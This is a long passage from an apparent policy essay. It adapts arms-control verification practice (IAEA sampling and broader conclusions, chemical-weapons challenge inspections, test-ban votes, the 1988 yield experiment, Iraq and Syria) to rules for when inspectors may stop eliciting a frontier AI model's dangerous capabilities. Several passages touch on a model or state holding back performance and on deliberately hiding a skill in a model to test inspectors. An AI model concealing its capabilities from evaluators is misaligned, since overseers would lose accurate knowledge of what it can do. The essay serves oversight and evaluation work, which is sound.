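A single trial of a model is also less reliable than a single measurement of a can. Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A method that succeeds 30 percent of the time has about a 17 percent chance of failing five times in a row, so inspectors who gave each combination five runs could dismiss one that worked.

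The formula is too pessimistic in one respect. Nuclear inspectors choose cans at random so that the operator cannot predict which ones they will open, whereas good testers read failed runs, see where the model got stuck and try something that might help. A skilled team might therefore find the one useful combination long before its 563rd trial, but nobody could calculate the probability of that in advance.

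Sampling would still be useful wherever an AI inspection involves a finite list. If inspectors suspect that some of the records from 200 test runs have been altered, they can compare 51 records, chosen at random, with a protected copy. If eight or more had been altered, the inspectors would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them. They could also re-mark a random sample of graded answers.

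The structure of the IAEA's goal may be more useful than its formula. Under the IAEA's 2001 glossary, inspectors fully attain the goal for a plant when they have done all the prescribed checks and resolved, in good time, every anomaly involving a significant quantity or more. One unexplained discrepancy of that size can therefore leave an inspection unfinished even after inspectors have used their full effort. A plateau rule could include a similar condition. If a model's curve is flat at the end of the budget but one run scored far above the rest for unknown reasons, the inspectors should have to explain that run before they close the inspection.

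Negotiators would also have to decide whether to put the numbers in the treaty or in a technical manual. The IAEA warns that its glossary has no legal status and should not be used to settle disputes over definitions. This makes its figures easier to revise. The 2001 edition listed two detection levels and the 2022 edition listed three, without any change to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A flatness threshold in a manual would be just as easy to update as models improve, but a state that disliked an inspection's result could object that it had agreed only to the treaty. One compromise would be to define the threshold in the treaty and let the inspectorate revise its value by an agreed procedure.

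### Inspections that stop when the time runs out

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the simplest stopping rule, a time limit. Any party that suspects another of a breach can request a challenge inspection, in which an international team visits the suspected site. The inspection can last no more than 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to an extension, according to the rules reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

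The inspectors also may not see everything in that time. The inspected state can wait up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country's point of entry before giving it access to the site. During the inspection, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected breach.

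The Convention addresses this problem by requiring the inspectors' report to include both their factual findings and an assessment of how much access and cooperation they received and how far it allowed them to do their job. A team can therefore use all 84 hours and still report that it could not settle the matter. An AI inspection would benefit from the same assessment. If inspectors use the whole budget and record a flat performance curve, but had a slow connection or could not fine-tune the model, their report should describe both the curve and the restrictions. Baker and colleagues suggest a stronger response to obstruction. A treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a breach of procedure, and parties could presume that it indicates a real violation.

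The Convention's protections for secrets are harder to copy in AI inspections. Inspectors can do useful work at a chemical plant after the operator has logged off its computers, but AI inspectors need to test the computer system itself. As with any deadline for AI tests, the inspected state could also keep to a limit in hours and still supply too few chips.

Nobody knows whether 84 hours is enough, because no state has ever used the procedure. In 2018 a gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as uncharted territory. A stopping rule has no effect if nobody is willing to start an inspection, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power as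 its patron. They propose that unusual patterns of chip use should trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation.

### A longer limit with a decision in the middle

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's more elaborate rule, inspectors report partway through and states vote on what happens next. The treaty is not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. In total, 178 states had ratified it by March 10, 2026, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Inspectors have rehearsed the procedure but never carried it out under the treaty.

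If monitoring stations detect a possible nuclear explosion, a party may ask for an on-site inspection. The treaty allows 60 days from the date of approval and an extension of up to 70 more. The inspectors must send a progress report within the first 25 days. An Executive Council of 51 states makes the decisions:

| Decision | Votes required |
|---|---|
| Start the inspection | At least 30 members must vote in favour |
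| Continue after the progress report | The inspection continues unless 26 members vote to stop it |
| Drill for radioactive samples | 26 members must vote in favour |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | 26 members must vote in favour |
| End the inspection early, on the team's recommendation | It ends unless 34 members vote to keep it open |

If the Council splits 25 to 25 with one abstention, the inspection continues after the progress report, because stopping it takes a majority. The same split on a request for more time would end the inspection at day 60, because an extension also needs a majority. The drafters thus made it hard to stop an inspection in its first two months but easy to refuse a longer one. The parties to an AI treaty would have to make a similar choice about evaluations in which the model's measured performance is still rising when the budget runs out.

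The permitted methods also become more intrusive as the inspection proceeds. Until the Council has considered the progress report, inspectors may search visually, measure radiation, take environmental samples and monitor for aftershocks. If the inspection continues, they may also use ground-penetrating radar, active seismic surveys and magnetic mapping. Drilling requires a separate vote.

This structure would suit a plateau rule well. Inspectors could begin with prompts, tools and longer runs, and present the capability curve in a progress report partway through the budget. If the curve was still rising, or the model was already close to the capability limit, the inspection could move to methods that need deeper access, such as fine-tuning. But a flat curve should not automatically end the testing, because fine-tuning might reveal that the plateau under the milder methods was false. The parties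 would therefore have to require at least some fine-tuning in every inspection.

Regular votes have a political downside. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) examined cases under the chemical and biological weapons conventions and found that formal requests for clarification attract a lot of publicity, which states could misuse. It argues that states build confidence more easily in private. A plateau rule might lead to fewer public quarrels if states used the shape of the curve to settle routine questions and a council voted only on unusual ones.

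A deadline is more reasonable for a test-ban inspection than for an AI evaluation, for two reasons. The search area is limited to 1,000 square kilometres, so the team can track how much ground it has covered. The evidence also fades, because aftershocks die away and some of the radioactive gases that indicate a test decay within weeks. After a few months, inspectors gain less from each extra day. A stored model does not decay, and testers may get more out of it later, when they have better techniques.

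The treaty also shows the danger of making a list of methods too hard to change. Inspectors may use only the techniques named in the protocol, a detailed annex to the treaty. According to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' briefing book, the parties can change some technical parts of the protocol by a simplified procedure, but not the part on inspections. Adding a technique would require a formal amendment, which a single opposing vote could defeat. Methods of testing AI models change too quickly for such a rule, unlike methods of finding a bomb crater or cavity.

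### Yearly quotas and the quarrel over three inspections or seven

Some treaties limit the number of inspections in a year. Under New START, which capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and checked whether it carried the number of warheads the inspected country had declared.

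Those visits have stopped. The two countries suspended them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its implementation of the inspection provisions in February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States had not responded to a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits informally. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) mentions reports that the two governments will keep talking about a successor treaty.

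A quota limits the burden of inspection over a year but doesn't determine when a single inspection is complete. New START didn't need a rule for that because each visit had a narrow purpose. Counting the warheads on one missile gives a definite answer, and the host could not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose. An AI treaty might use a quota to limit how many models an inspectorate could test each year, or how often a state could demand a new test of the same model. It would still need a rule for when each test is complete, because a quota of 18 shallow evaluations could be less useful than two thorough ones.

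Disagreement over a quota can also defeat a treaty. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both knew that seismic stations could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert and that each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

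Science could not have settled the number of inspections, as a simple example shows. Suppose that 70 seismic events in a year looked suspicious and that one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose events at random would have had a 10 percent chance of visiting the right one with seven inspections, and about a 4 percent chance with three. If five of the events were secret tests, the chances of visiting at least one would have been about 42 and 20 percent. The figure of 70 is invented, but for any large number of suspicious events, seven inspections would have been better than three and neither would have come close to certainty. Governments could have used such calculations to estimate the chance of detection for each number of inspections, but not to determine whether a 20 percent chance was enough to deter cheating.

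The parties to an AI treaty would face the same difficulty in setting an effort budget. If one side wants 50 million tokens per run and the other wants 100 million, experiments can measure how much scores rise between the two, but governments would have to decide how much missed improvement to accept. A plateau rule might make the bargaining easier, because a side that doubted 50 million tokens was enough might accept that budget if testing had to continue whenever scores were still rising steeply at the end.

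Opponents of a treaty can also exploit uncertainty about methods. Daley describes how opponents of a complete test ban pointed to cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. The technique was real, but how well it would work in practice was uncertain. Opponents assumed conditions favourable to cheating and argued that any remaining chance of evasion ruled out a treaty. An opponent of an AI treaty could argue similarly about any elicitation method that inspectors had not tried. If the parties had agreed on search axes, the opponent would have to explain why they should add the method, though this would not answer every such argument.

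### A limit that the two sides measured differently

Parties can dispute compliance with even a precise limit for years when they do not trust the measurement. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. For more than a decade afterward, American officials estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded far away. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Soviet officials denied them, and many Western seismologists thought the American estimates were too high.

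The disagreement was about how to turn a seismic magnitude into an explosive yield. Seismologists use a relation of this form:

m = a + b log10(Y)

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from explosions of known size. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada. But the rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more seismic energy than the rock beneath the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. An explosion at Semipalatinsk therefore produced a higher magnitude than one of the same size in Nevada, so a had to be higher for Semipalatinsk.

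A small mistake in *a* has a large effect on the estimated yield. If *b* is 0.75, a typical value, and analysts used a value of *a* that was 0.3 too low for the Soviet site, they would overestimate every yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A permitted test of 100 kilotons would appear to be about 250 kilotons. More recordings from the same distant stations would reduce the random error but not this bias.

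To address this problem, the treaty provided for the two states to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests so that each could calibrate its estimates. The exchange was to happen only after ratification, however, and the US Senate did not approve the treaty for years, partly because of doubts about verification. The two states broke the deadlock with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. At each site, teams buried a cable near the explosive. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the wave's speed indicated the yield without any assumption about how waves travel through the Earth. Both countries also recorded the seismic waves, so they could compare the two methods on the same explosions.

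In 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of the largest tests, and the treaty entered into force that December. Greatly improved relations helped make this possible, and so did the experiment, which gave both governments shared data on a question they had previously argued about from separate records.

States could hold a similar exercise for AI before they negotiate a threshold for calling a curve flat. Testers from each side, and from any future inspectorate, would evaluate the same openly available model with the same budget and compare their capability curves. If one team's curve levelled off at 30 percent and another team reached 60, everyone would learn that the lower plateau was not the model's limit, and no state would have to expose a secret model. Daley also recommends joint testing before governments commit to positions. He cites the Group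 of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test ban's monitoring system, but he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

The two governments in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty also agreed not to count one or two slight, accidental breaches a year as violations, because weapon designers could not predict yields exactly. An AI treaty would need a similar margin around its numbers, since a few lucky runs can move a score across a threshold.

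In 1988, the cable gave scientists a more direct way to measure what they disputed, so they could correct the seismic estimates against it. The comparison fails because AI testers have no such instrument for measuring the most a model can do. By comparing teams, they can discover that one method is worse than another, but not how far the best one falls short of that maximum. They could come closer by training a model to have a particular skill, hiding that skill, and seeing whether inspectors who don't know how it was hidden can bring it out. Success would show that their methods can find a skill hidden in that way, though perhaps not one hidden in another.

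A calibration for AI would also go out of date sooner than one for nuclear tests. The geology of Semipalatinsk did not change between tests, so a correction worked out in 1988 remained useful. Newer models tend to benefit from larger token budgets, so the parties to an AI treaty would have to repeat the joint exercise for each new generation.

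## Arms-control inspections that end on a judgement of completeness

Counting the cans in a declared store is simpler than finding out whether the state has a second store it never mentioned. A sampling formula or an 84-hour limit cannot establish whether a second store exists, because nobody outside the government knows how much there might be to find. Inspectors have to judge from everything they have learned whether the state's account is complete. Testers who say that a model has no further dangerous capability make a similar judgement.

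### The IAEA's broader conclusion

For decades the IAEA seldom looked for stores of nuclear material that a state had not declared. Its inspectors checked that the state's first report was correct and then went from one listed site to the next. The IAEA later acknowledged in its bulletin that they had tacitly assumed the list was complete. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme in Iraq, whose declared material had passed its checks. Member states responded with the additional protocol, an optional agreement that gives the agency more information and access to more places.

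If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, the IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. Analysts start from the state's declarations, which now cover uranium mines, some research and the export of specialised equipment. They compare these with inspectors' findings, dust samples that may carry traces of enrichment, satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments. They look for inconsistencies, such as a state that reports no enrichment work but buys centrifuge parts.

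A history of the South African case from Harvard's Belfer Center quotes the agency's wording. The agency's staff found no indication of undeclared material or activities and "on this basis" concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Inferring that there is no secret plant from the absence of any sign of one is sound only if such a plant would probably have left signs that the analysts could see. Similarly, a plateau in measured performance supports a claim about a model's limit only if the testers' methods would probably have brought out a stronger performance had the model been capable of it.

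Many states have not reached this stage. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, 137 of which had both agreements in force. It drew the broader conclusion for 75. For 61 others it could conclude only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use. In a 2026 statement to the agency's board, the EU also counted 75 states with the broader conclusion, and 63 whose evaluation was still going on. The IAEA can therefore leave a case open without accusing the state, and an AI inspectorate would need the same option.

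The conclusion covers one year at a time. The United Arab Emirates received it for the fourth year running (Rasheed, 2026, *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*). If new evidence casts doubt on a state, the IAEA can decline to repeat the conclusion without having to prove that last year's was wrong.

### Objections to judging states one by one

The IAEA plans its inspections using a state-level approach. Analysts consider the state as a whole, identify the fastest routes by which it could obtain material for a bomb, and concentrate on those. They also weigh factors specific to the state, such as the plants it has, the quality of its own accounting for nuclear material, and how well it has cooperated.

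Between 2012 and 2014, as the agency prepared to extend this approach to more states, Russia and several other members objected. They argued that staff would judge subjectively which governments deserved suspicion, and that foreign intelligence services could steer inspections by choosing what information to share. They also complained that member states had never approved the change. Supporters replied that a uniform checklist sent most inspectors to countries with many nuclear plants, such as Canada, Germany and Japan, even if there was little reason to worry about them.

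The agency's staff answered in 2014 with a long supplement that explained the factors and their intended use. According to the IAEA's 2025 safeguards report, member states welcomed these clarifications in a General Conference resolution. Publishing the factors made the judgements easier to check, but someone still has to decide how cooperative a state has been.

### How inspectors checked South Africa's declaration

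South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and sent the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that autumn. It had run enrichment plants for years without full international inspection, so other states wanted to know whether the list was complete. The IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to check.

Inspectors had one great advantage. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of waste, called tails, and no uranium-235 vanishes on the way. If inspectors know how much uranium went in, they can calculate how much product should have come out:

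P = F(f − w) / (p − w)

Here P is the weight of the product, F is the weight of the natural uranium fed in, and f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the tails. Suppose a plant used 100 tonnes of natural uranium, with 0.711 percent uranium-235, to make uranium enriched to 90 percent. It produced about 458 kilograms if the tails contained 0.30 percent uranium-235, and about 514 kilograms if they contained 0.25 percent. The difference includes about 50 kilograms of uranium-235, or two significant quantities.

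A small error about the tails could therefore hide a weapon or suggest one that did not exist. The agency's first calculations for South Africa's pilot plant did not balance. Its staff accepted that the plant's output was consistent with the declaration only after going through years of daily operating records with the people who had run the plant. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who worked on safeguards at the agency, write that this depended heavily on South African help with access to closed plants and operating archives.

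In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, and had later dismantled them. The uranium from the bombs was already in the declared inventory, so the list of material could be right even though the government had not disclosed that the material had been used in weapons. The inspectors now also had to check that the weapons programme had ended. They interviewed staff, examined the remaining equipment and watched workers fill in the shafts dug for a nuclear test.

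According to South African History Online, the government had destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents about the weapons. But the plant's operating records, which mattered more for the uranium calculation, survived. South Africa also invited the inspectors to visit any site connected with the old programme, then or later if new questions arose. In 1993 the agency reported finding no indication that the inventory was incomplete or that the weapons programme had continued. Its first broader conclusion about South Africa came nearly two decades after the original declaration.

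The IAEA's inspectors could judge whether the declaration was complete because they had a physical total to compare it with and the government wanted them to succeed. Inspectors of AI models could also have the government's help, but they would have no such total.

### Iraq's "full, final and complete" declarations

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA led the nuclear inspections, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) led the rest. Iraq would remain under economic sanctions until the Council accepted that it had complied.

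In August 1991 the Council demanded a "full, final and complete" disclosure. Iraq submitted several documents under that name over the following years, and inspectors kept finding evidence that contradicted them. Iraq denied having made biological weapons until July 1995, by which time UNSCOM had traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraqi hospitals could use. That August Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and it handed over many documents found on a chicken farm. Its later declarations were much more accurate, but few governments were willing to trust them.

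Iraq had also ruined much of its own evidence. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many weapons and kept few records, so years later it still could not prove what had happened to them. Iraq declared that it had used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but one of its air force documents gave the figure as 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq might have hidden them, or a clerk might have miscounted, and inspectors could not find out which by searching more buildings.

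The nuclear inspections went better. The IAEA told the Security Council in April 2003 that there were no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues when inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA had cautioned in 1999 that it could not be absolutely certain, because Iraq might have hidden material or equipment. A UN panel judged that same year that "the bulk" of Iraq's banned programmes was gone but that important questions remained. Most of them concerned chemical and biological weapons, which a state can make with equipment that pesticide and vaccine factories also use.

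In December 1999 the Council tried to turn this open-ended inquiry into a list. Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and told it to identify the "key remaining disarmament tasks". The Council wanted a precise statement of what Iraq had to do for each task. It also said it intended to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated fully for 120 days after a new monitoring system was working. The resolution came closer to a written completion criterion than any other document in the case.

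Iraq kept the inspectors out until November 2002, when the United States was already preparing for war. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (March 6, 2003) grouped the open questions into clusters over 173 pages. UNMOVIC highlighted a dozen issues from these, which the Arms Control Association summarised at the time. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's head, told the Security Council that month that he needed either "the proscribed items, if they exist" or credible accounts of the missing weapons. He expected the key tasks to take months, even if Iraq helped. The inspectors left on March 18, and the American-led invasion began two days later.

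The Iraq Survey Group, a mostly American team of more than a thousand people, then searched the occupied country. David Kay, its first leader, told the US Senate in January 2004 that the search had been intense enough to make large stockpiles of deployed chemical and biological weapons unlikely (UNMOVIC, 2004). He was reasoning from a plateau, judging by how hard people had looked and how little they had found. The group's final report, later that year, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not rebuilt its nuclear programme, though Saddam Hussein hoped to revive some weapons work once sanctions ended. Even this search had missed thousands of chemical shells, bombs and warheads made before 1991, which American and Iraqi troops came across over the next several years.

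### Would a plateau rule have helped in Iraq?

Suppose resolution 1284 had required inspectors to stop once an agreed number of visits, using agreed methods, turned up almost nothing new. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. It found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew further than the Council allowed, but no stockpiles. A curve of weapons found against visits made would have been almost flat, and it would have been correct to infer from it that few weapons remained.

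In 1994 the same rule, which counts only finds, could have ended the inspections too early, because inspectors had found no biological weapons in three years of work. They had visited Al Hakam, the main production plant, but Iraq had passed it off as an animal-feed factory. UNSCOM had the plant demolished in 1996, after Iraq admitted what it was.

The Council would also have had to agree on what to plot. UNMOVIC tracked both weapons and unanswered questions, and it was making slow progress on both. Governments that wanted to end the inspections could have cited the lack of new weapons finds as a sign that few weapons were left, while governments that wanted a war could have cited the unanswered questions as a sign that the inquiry was stuck.

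Even governments that agreed on the curve could have drawn different conclusions from it. Let p be the probability a government gives to hidden weapons before the search, and d the chance that inspectors would find them if they existed. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of hidden weapons is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

A government that began 90 percent sure that weapons were hidden, and gave inspectors a 30 percent chance of finding them, would still be about 86 percent sure after inspectors found nothing. A government that began at 50 percent, and gave inspectors an 80 percent chance, would drop to about 17 percent. These figures are invented, but governments really did disagree in this way. A plateau rule would have recorded the number of visits, but not how likely those visits were to find hidden weapons.

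Iraq also had reason to doubt that finishing the inspections would benefit it. In 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. A completion rule gives the inspected state little reason to cooperate when a government with a veto has said it may ignore the result.

So a plateau rule would probably not have prevented the invasion. It might have helped governments that were undecided in early 2003, because UNMOVIC could have shown them how much of an agreed search it had finished and how little it had found. To avoid the mistake of 1994, the rule would also have had to stop inspectors from closing the case while they had strong evidence, such as the unexplained growth medium, that the declaration was false. AI inspectors would need a similar restriction when there were signs that a state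 or a model was holding back.

### Syria before and after the change of government

The inspectors' skill does not explain why the South African case closed and the Iraqi one did not. Demetrius Perricos helped check South Africa's declaration and later became a senior official at UNMOVIC, the UN body that inspected Iraq. Syria shows more clearly what cooperation can change, because its government was replaced while the treaty and the inspecting organisation stayed the same.

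Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped destroy them. But inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, found gaps in the declaration almost at once. By September 2021 Syria had amended it 17 times and 20 issues remained open, according to Al-Bab (2021), a website on Arab affairs. Syria had also refused a visa to an inspector who had visited many times before. When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW (2024) still listed 19 open issues. Some concerned weapons Syria might never have declared, and others concerned declared weapons whose fate nobody could verify.

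The number of resolved issues barely changed for three years, a false plateau caused largely by the Assad government withholding access and documents. The new authorities let inspectors into places that Assad's officials had kept from them. In May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. By then, the organisation had visited more than 20 of the more than 100 undeclared locations that may have been connected with chemical weapons.

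In June Syria added a production facility, two storage sites, munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents to its declaration. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (Arab News, *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*). By October the government said it had handed over more than 100,000 documents (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). The Syrian state news agency SANA reported that in early November inspectors identified more equipment that had probably served to produce or use chemical weapons (*OPCW praises Syria's cooperation in destroying weapons*, 2026).

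Cooperation has not removed every obstacle to a complete declaration. The OPCW reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Land mines block access to some sites, Israeli air strikes have damaged others and interrupted the work, and Assad's officials hid or destroyed records. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said he doesn't believe "we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration" (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

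Member states have already relaxed their own test. In 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights in the OPCW until it had completed a set of measures, including resolving every open issue. In November 2025 they allowed the organisation's Executive Council to restore those rights in light of any progress. The Council did so in July 2026, although the OPCW had reported in May that Syria had not completed any of the measures. Restoring them helped to reward a cooperative government, but Syria recovered its rights before anyone could call its declaration complete.

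Russia, Assad's old ally, makes the opposite complaint about the inspectors. At the Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador accused the OPCW's staff of dragging out the process for more than a decade, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The discoveries in May make that hard to believe. Syria wants an agreed ending. Its delegation asked in November for a joint road map and a timetable, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

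### How much doubt a state can accept

If governments cannot get a fully accurate declaration, they have to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. American officials argued about this throughout the later Cold War. In the 1970s they said that verification of treaties with the Soviet Union had to be "adequate". Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, explained the standard in 1979 when he defended SALT II, a treaty on long-range missiles and bombers. He argued that the United States had to detect cheating large enough to threaten its security in time to respond, but did not have to catch every breach.

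Critics thought that this standard excused smaller violations. The Reagan administration promised "effective" verification instead and pressed for inspections on Soviet territory. But Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, used almost the same test when he defined the new term for the Senate in 1988. Under his definition, the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant breach of a treaty's limits in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union any benefit. Officials still disagreed about how large a violation had to be to count as significant, and how much intrusion to demand in order to find one.

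A radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia shows how the test works. American satellites spotted it under construction in 1983. Its position violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as the Soviet Union admitted in 1989, but it never became operational. The United States had years to object before the radar could have given the Soviet Union any military advantage. In Iraq, a few forgotten shells from the 1980s would have mattered much less by the same test than a hidden supply of anthrax.

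For an AI treaty, the test would be whether effort beyond the inspection's budget could raise a model's performance above the capability limit. If a model plateaus at 11 of 40 simulated networks and the limit is 20, two more successes would not matter, because it would take nine to reach the limit. The requirement to detect a violation in time is harder to meet. A state needs years to build a large radar, but it might improve a stored model's performance within days by giving it a better scaffold. Other governments might learn of the improvement only after someone had used the model. They would therefore have to rely less on early warning than the Cold War negotiators did, and insist on a wider gap between the plateau and the limit.

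## Agreeing how much effort to spend and which methods to try

A wide gap between a model's plateau and the capability limit protects the parties only if inspectors tried hard enough before the plateau appeared. Negotiators therefore have to agree on how much effort inspectors will spend and which kinds of method they will try. These decisions constrain each other, because every method a delegation adds leaves less effort for the rest. For example, an inspectorate limited to 4,800 runs can give 200 runs to each of 24 set-ups or 100 runs to each of 48.

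Researchers cannot tell the negotiators how much effort is enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that elicitation should be comparable to what a motivated bad actor would do. It adds that testers can always find some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear stopping point, and that how much effort is appropriate "remains an open question". An international network of government testing bodies had not settled the matter by February 2026 either, when AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what to prioritise in elicitation among its unanswered questions.

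### Tokens, money, working hours or days

Tokens are the easiest unit to audit, because software can record every one, but the parties still have to define which tokens count. An AI agent works in turns, and at each turn the model may reread the whole record of the run. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. After 100 turns the record contains 200,000 tokens, but the model has processed about 10.1 million if every rereading counts. A limit of 10 million tokens would end the run at about turn 100 if rereading counts, and at turn 5,000 if only new tokens do.

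A token also represents different amounts of work in different models. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, and large models do more computation for each token. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter (a weight it uses for that token). A run of 50 million tokens therefore takes about 10^19 operations on a model with 100 billion active parameters and about 10^20 on one with a trillion. The parties could count operations instead, but the inspected state would then have to disclose the number of active parameters, which developers often keep secret.

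As models improve, a fixed token budget can become more or less adequate. If a new model needs 5 million tokens for work that took its predecessor 20 million, a budget of 50 million covers more work than it used to. But the new model may also keep improving with more tokens long after its predecessor would have stalled, as AISI found with cyber tasks, and the same budget is then more likely to run out while performance is still rising.

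Money limits an attacker more directly than tokens do. If prices fell by 80 percent, a criminal could buy five times as many tokens for the $10 that AISI spent on an average run. Inspectors would fall behind if their budget were fixed in tokens rather than money. But an unreleased model has no market price, so the inspected state could charge a high one and leave the inspectors with fewer runs. States could avoid this by writing a sum of money into the treaty and converting it into tokens when the inspection opens, at the public price of a comparable model.

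A limit on working hours accounts for the human work of developing good methods, which a limit on tokens does not. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and a budget set only in tokens would let inspectors use it all on a poor method. But hours vary greatly in value. A specialist in network intrusion may spot in an afternoon what a newcomer would miss for a month, and a tester who directs 20 AI agents can try far more than one who types each prompt. As agents improve, testers will get more done in each hour.

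A treaty could at least set minimum qualifications for evaluators. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for AI developers does something similar. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, which covers the most advanced models, a doctorate relevant to the risk or three years' work in a directly relevant field can indicate that an evaluator is qualified.

Days are a poor measure of the amount of testing, but some work takes time however many chips testers have. They have to find out why a model failed before they choose the next change, and they cannot test a fine-tuned model until its training ends. The Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks and methods.

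These units fail in different ways, so the parties should combine them. They could set the main amount of testing in tokens, counted by an agreed method. A minimum number of hours from qualified staff would prevent inspectors from using the tokens carelessly, and a minimum number of days would leave time to learn from failures. Days should count only while the inspectors have the access the treaty promises. Otherwise the inspected state could use up the required days by supplying its chips late.

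### How large the budget should be

The EU Code requires developers to at least match the elicitation capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. AISI notes that these people differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. Drafters who adopted this standard would therefore have to specify which group to match. Suppose they chose a criminal gang that could spend $100,000 on breaking into one network. At $10 an attempt, the gang could try 10,000 times. To match that on each of 40 simulated networks, inspectors would need 400,000 attempts, which would cost $4 million. For $400,000, they could match the gang on four networks but would have weaker evidence about the other 36.

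Google DeepMind's researchers also considered putting more effort into testing than a likely attacker would put into an attack, but thought this was probably too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety. That is reasonable for a developer, whose staff could work on safeguards instead. Treaty parties might still choose the extra testing, because the result also has to convince a suspicious rival.

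Inspectors cannot match every attacker's resources. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a government may have a private database of software vulnerabilities that testers cannot use, and suggests setting the capability threshold conservatively to compensate. In a treaty between rivals, the user that one side fears most may be the other side's military, and no inspectorate could match its resources. The parties would need a lower capability limit to allow for methods that the inspectors could not reproduce.

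A promise to match attackers can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a developer's policy that listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use. The reviewers gave it 50 percent on this point because the developer had not explained why its tests were comprehensive enough or related them to the effort attackers might make.

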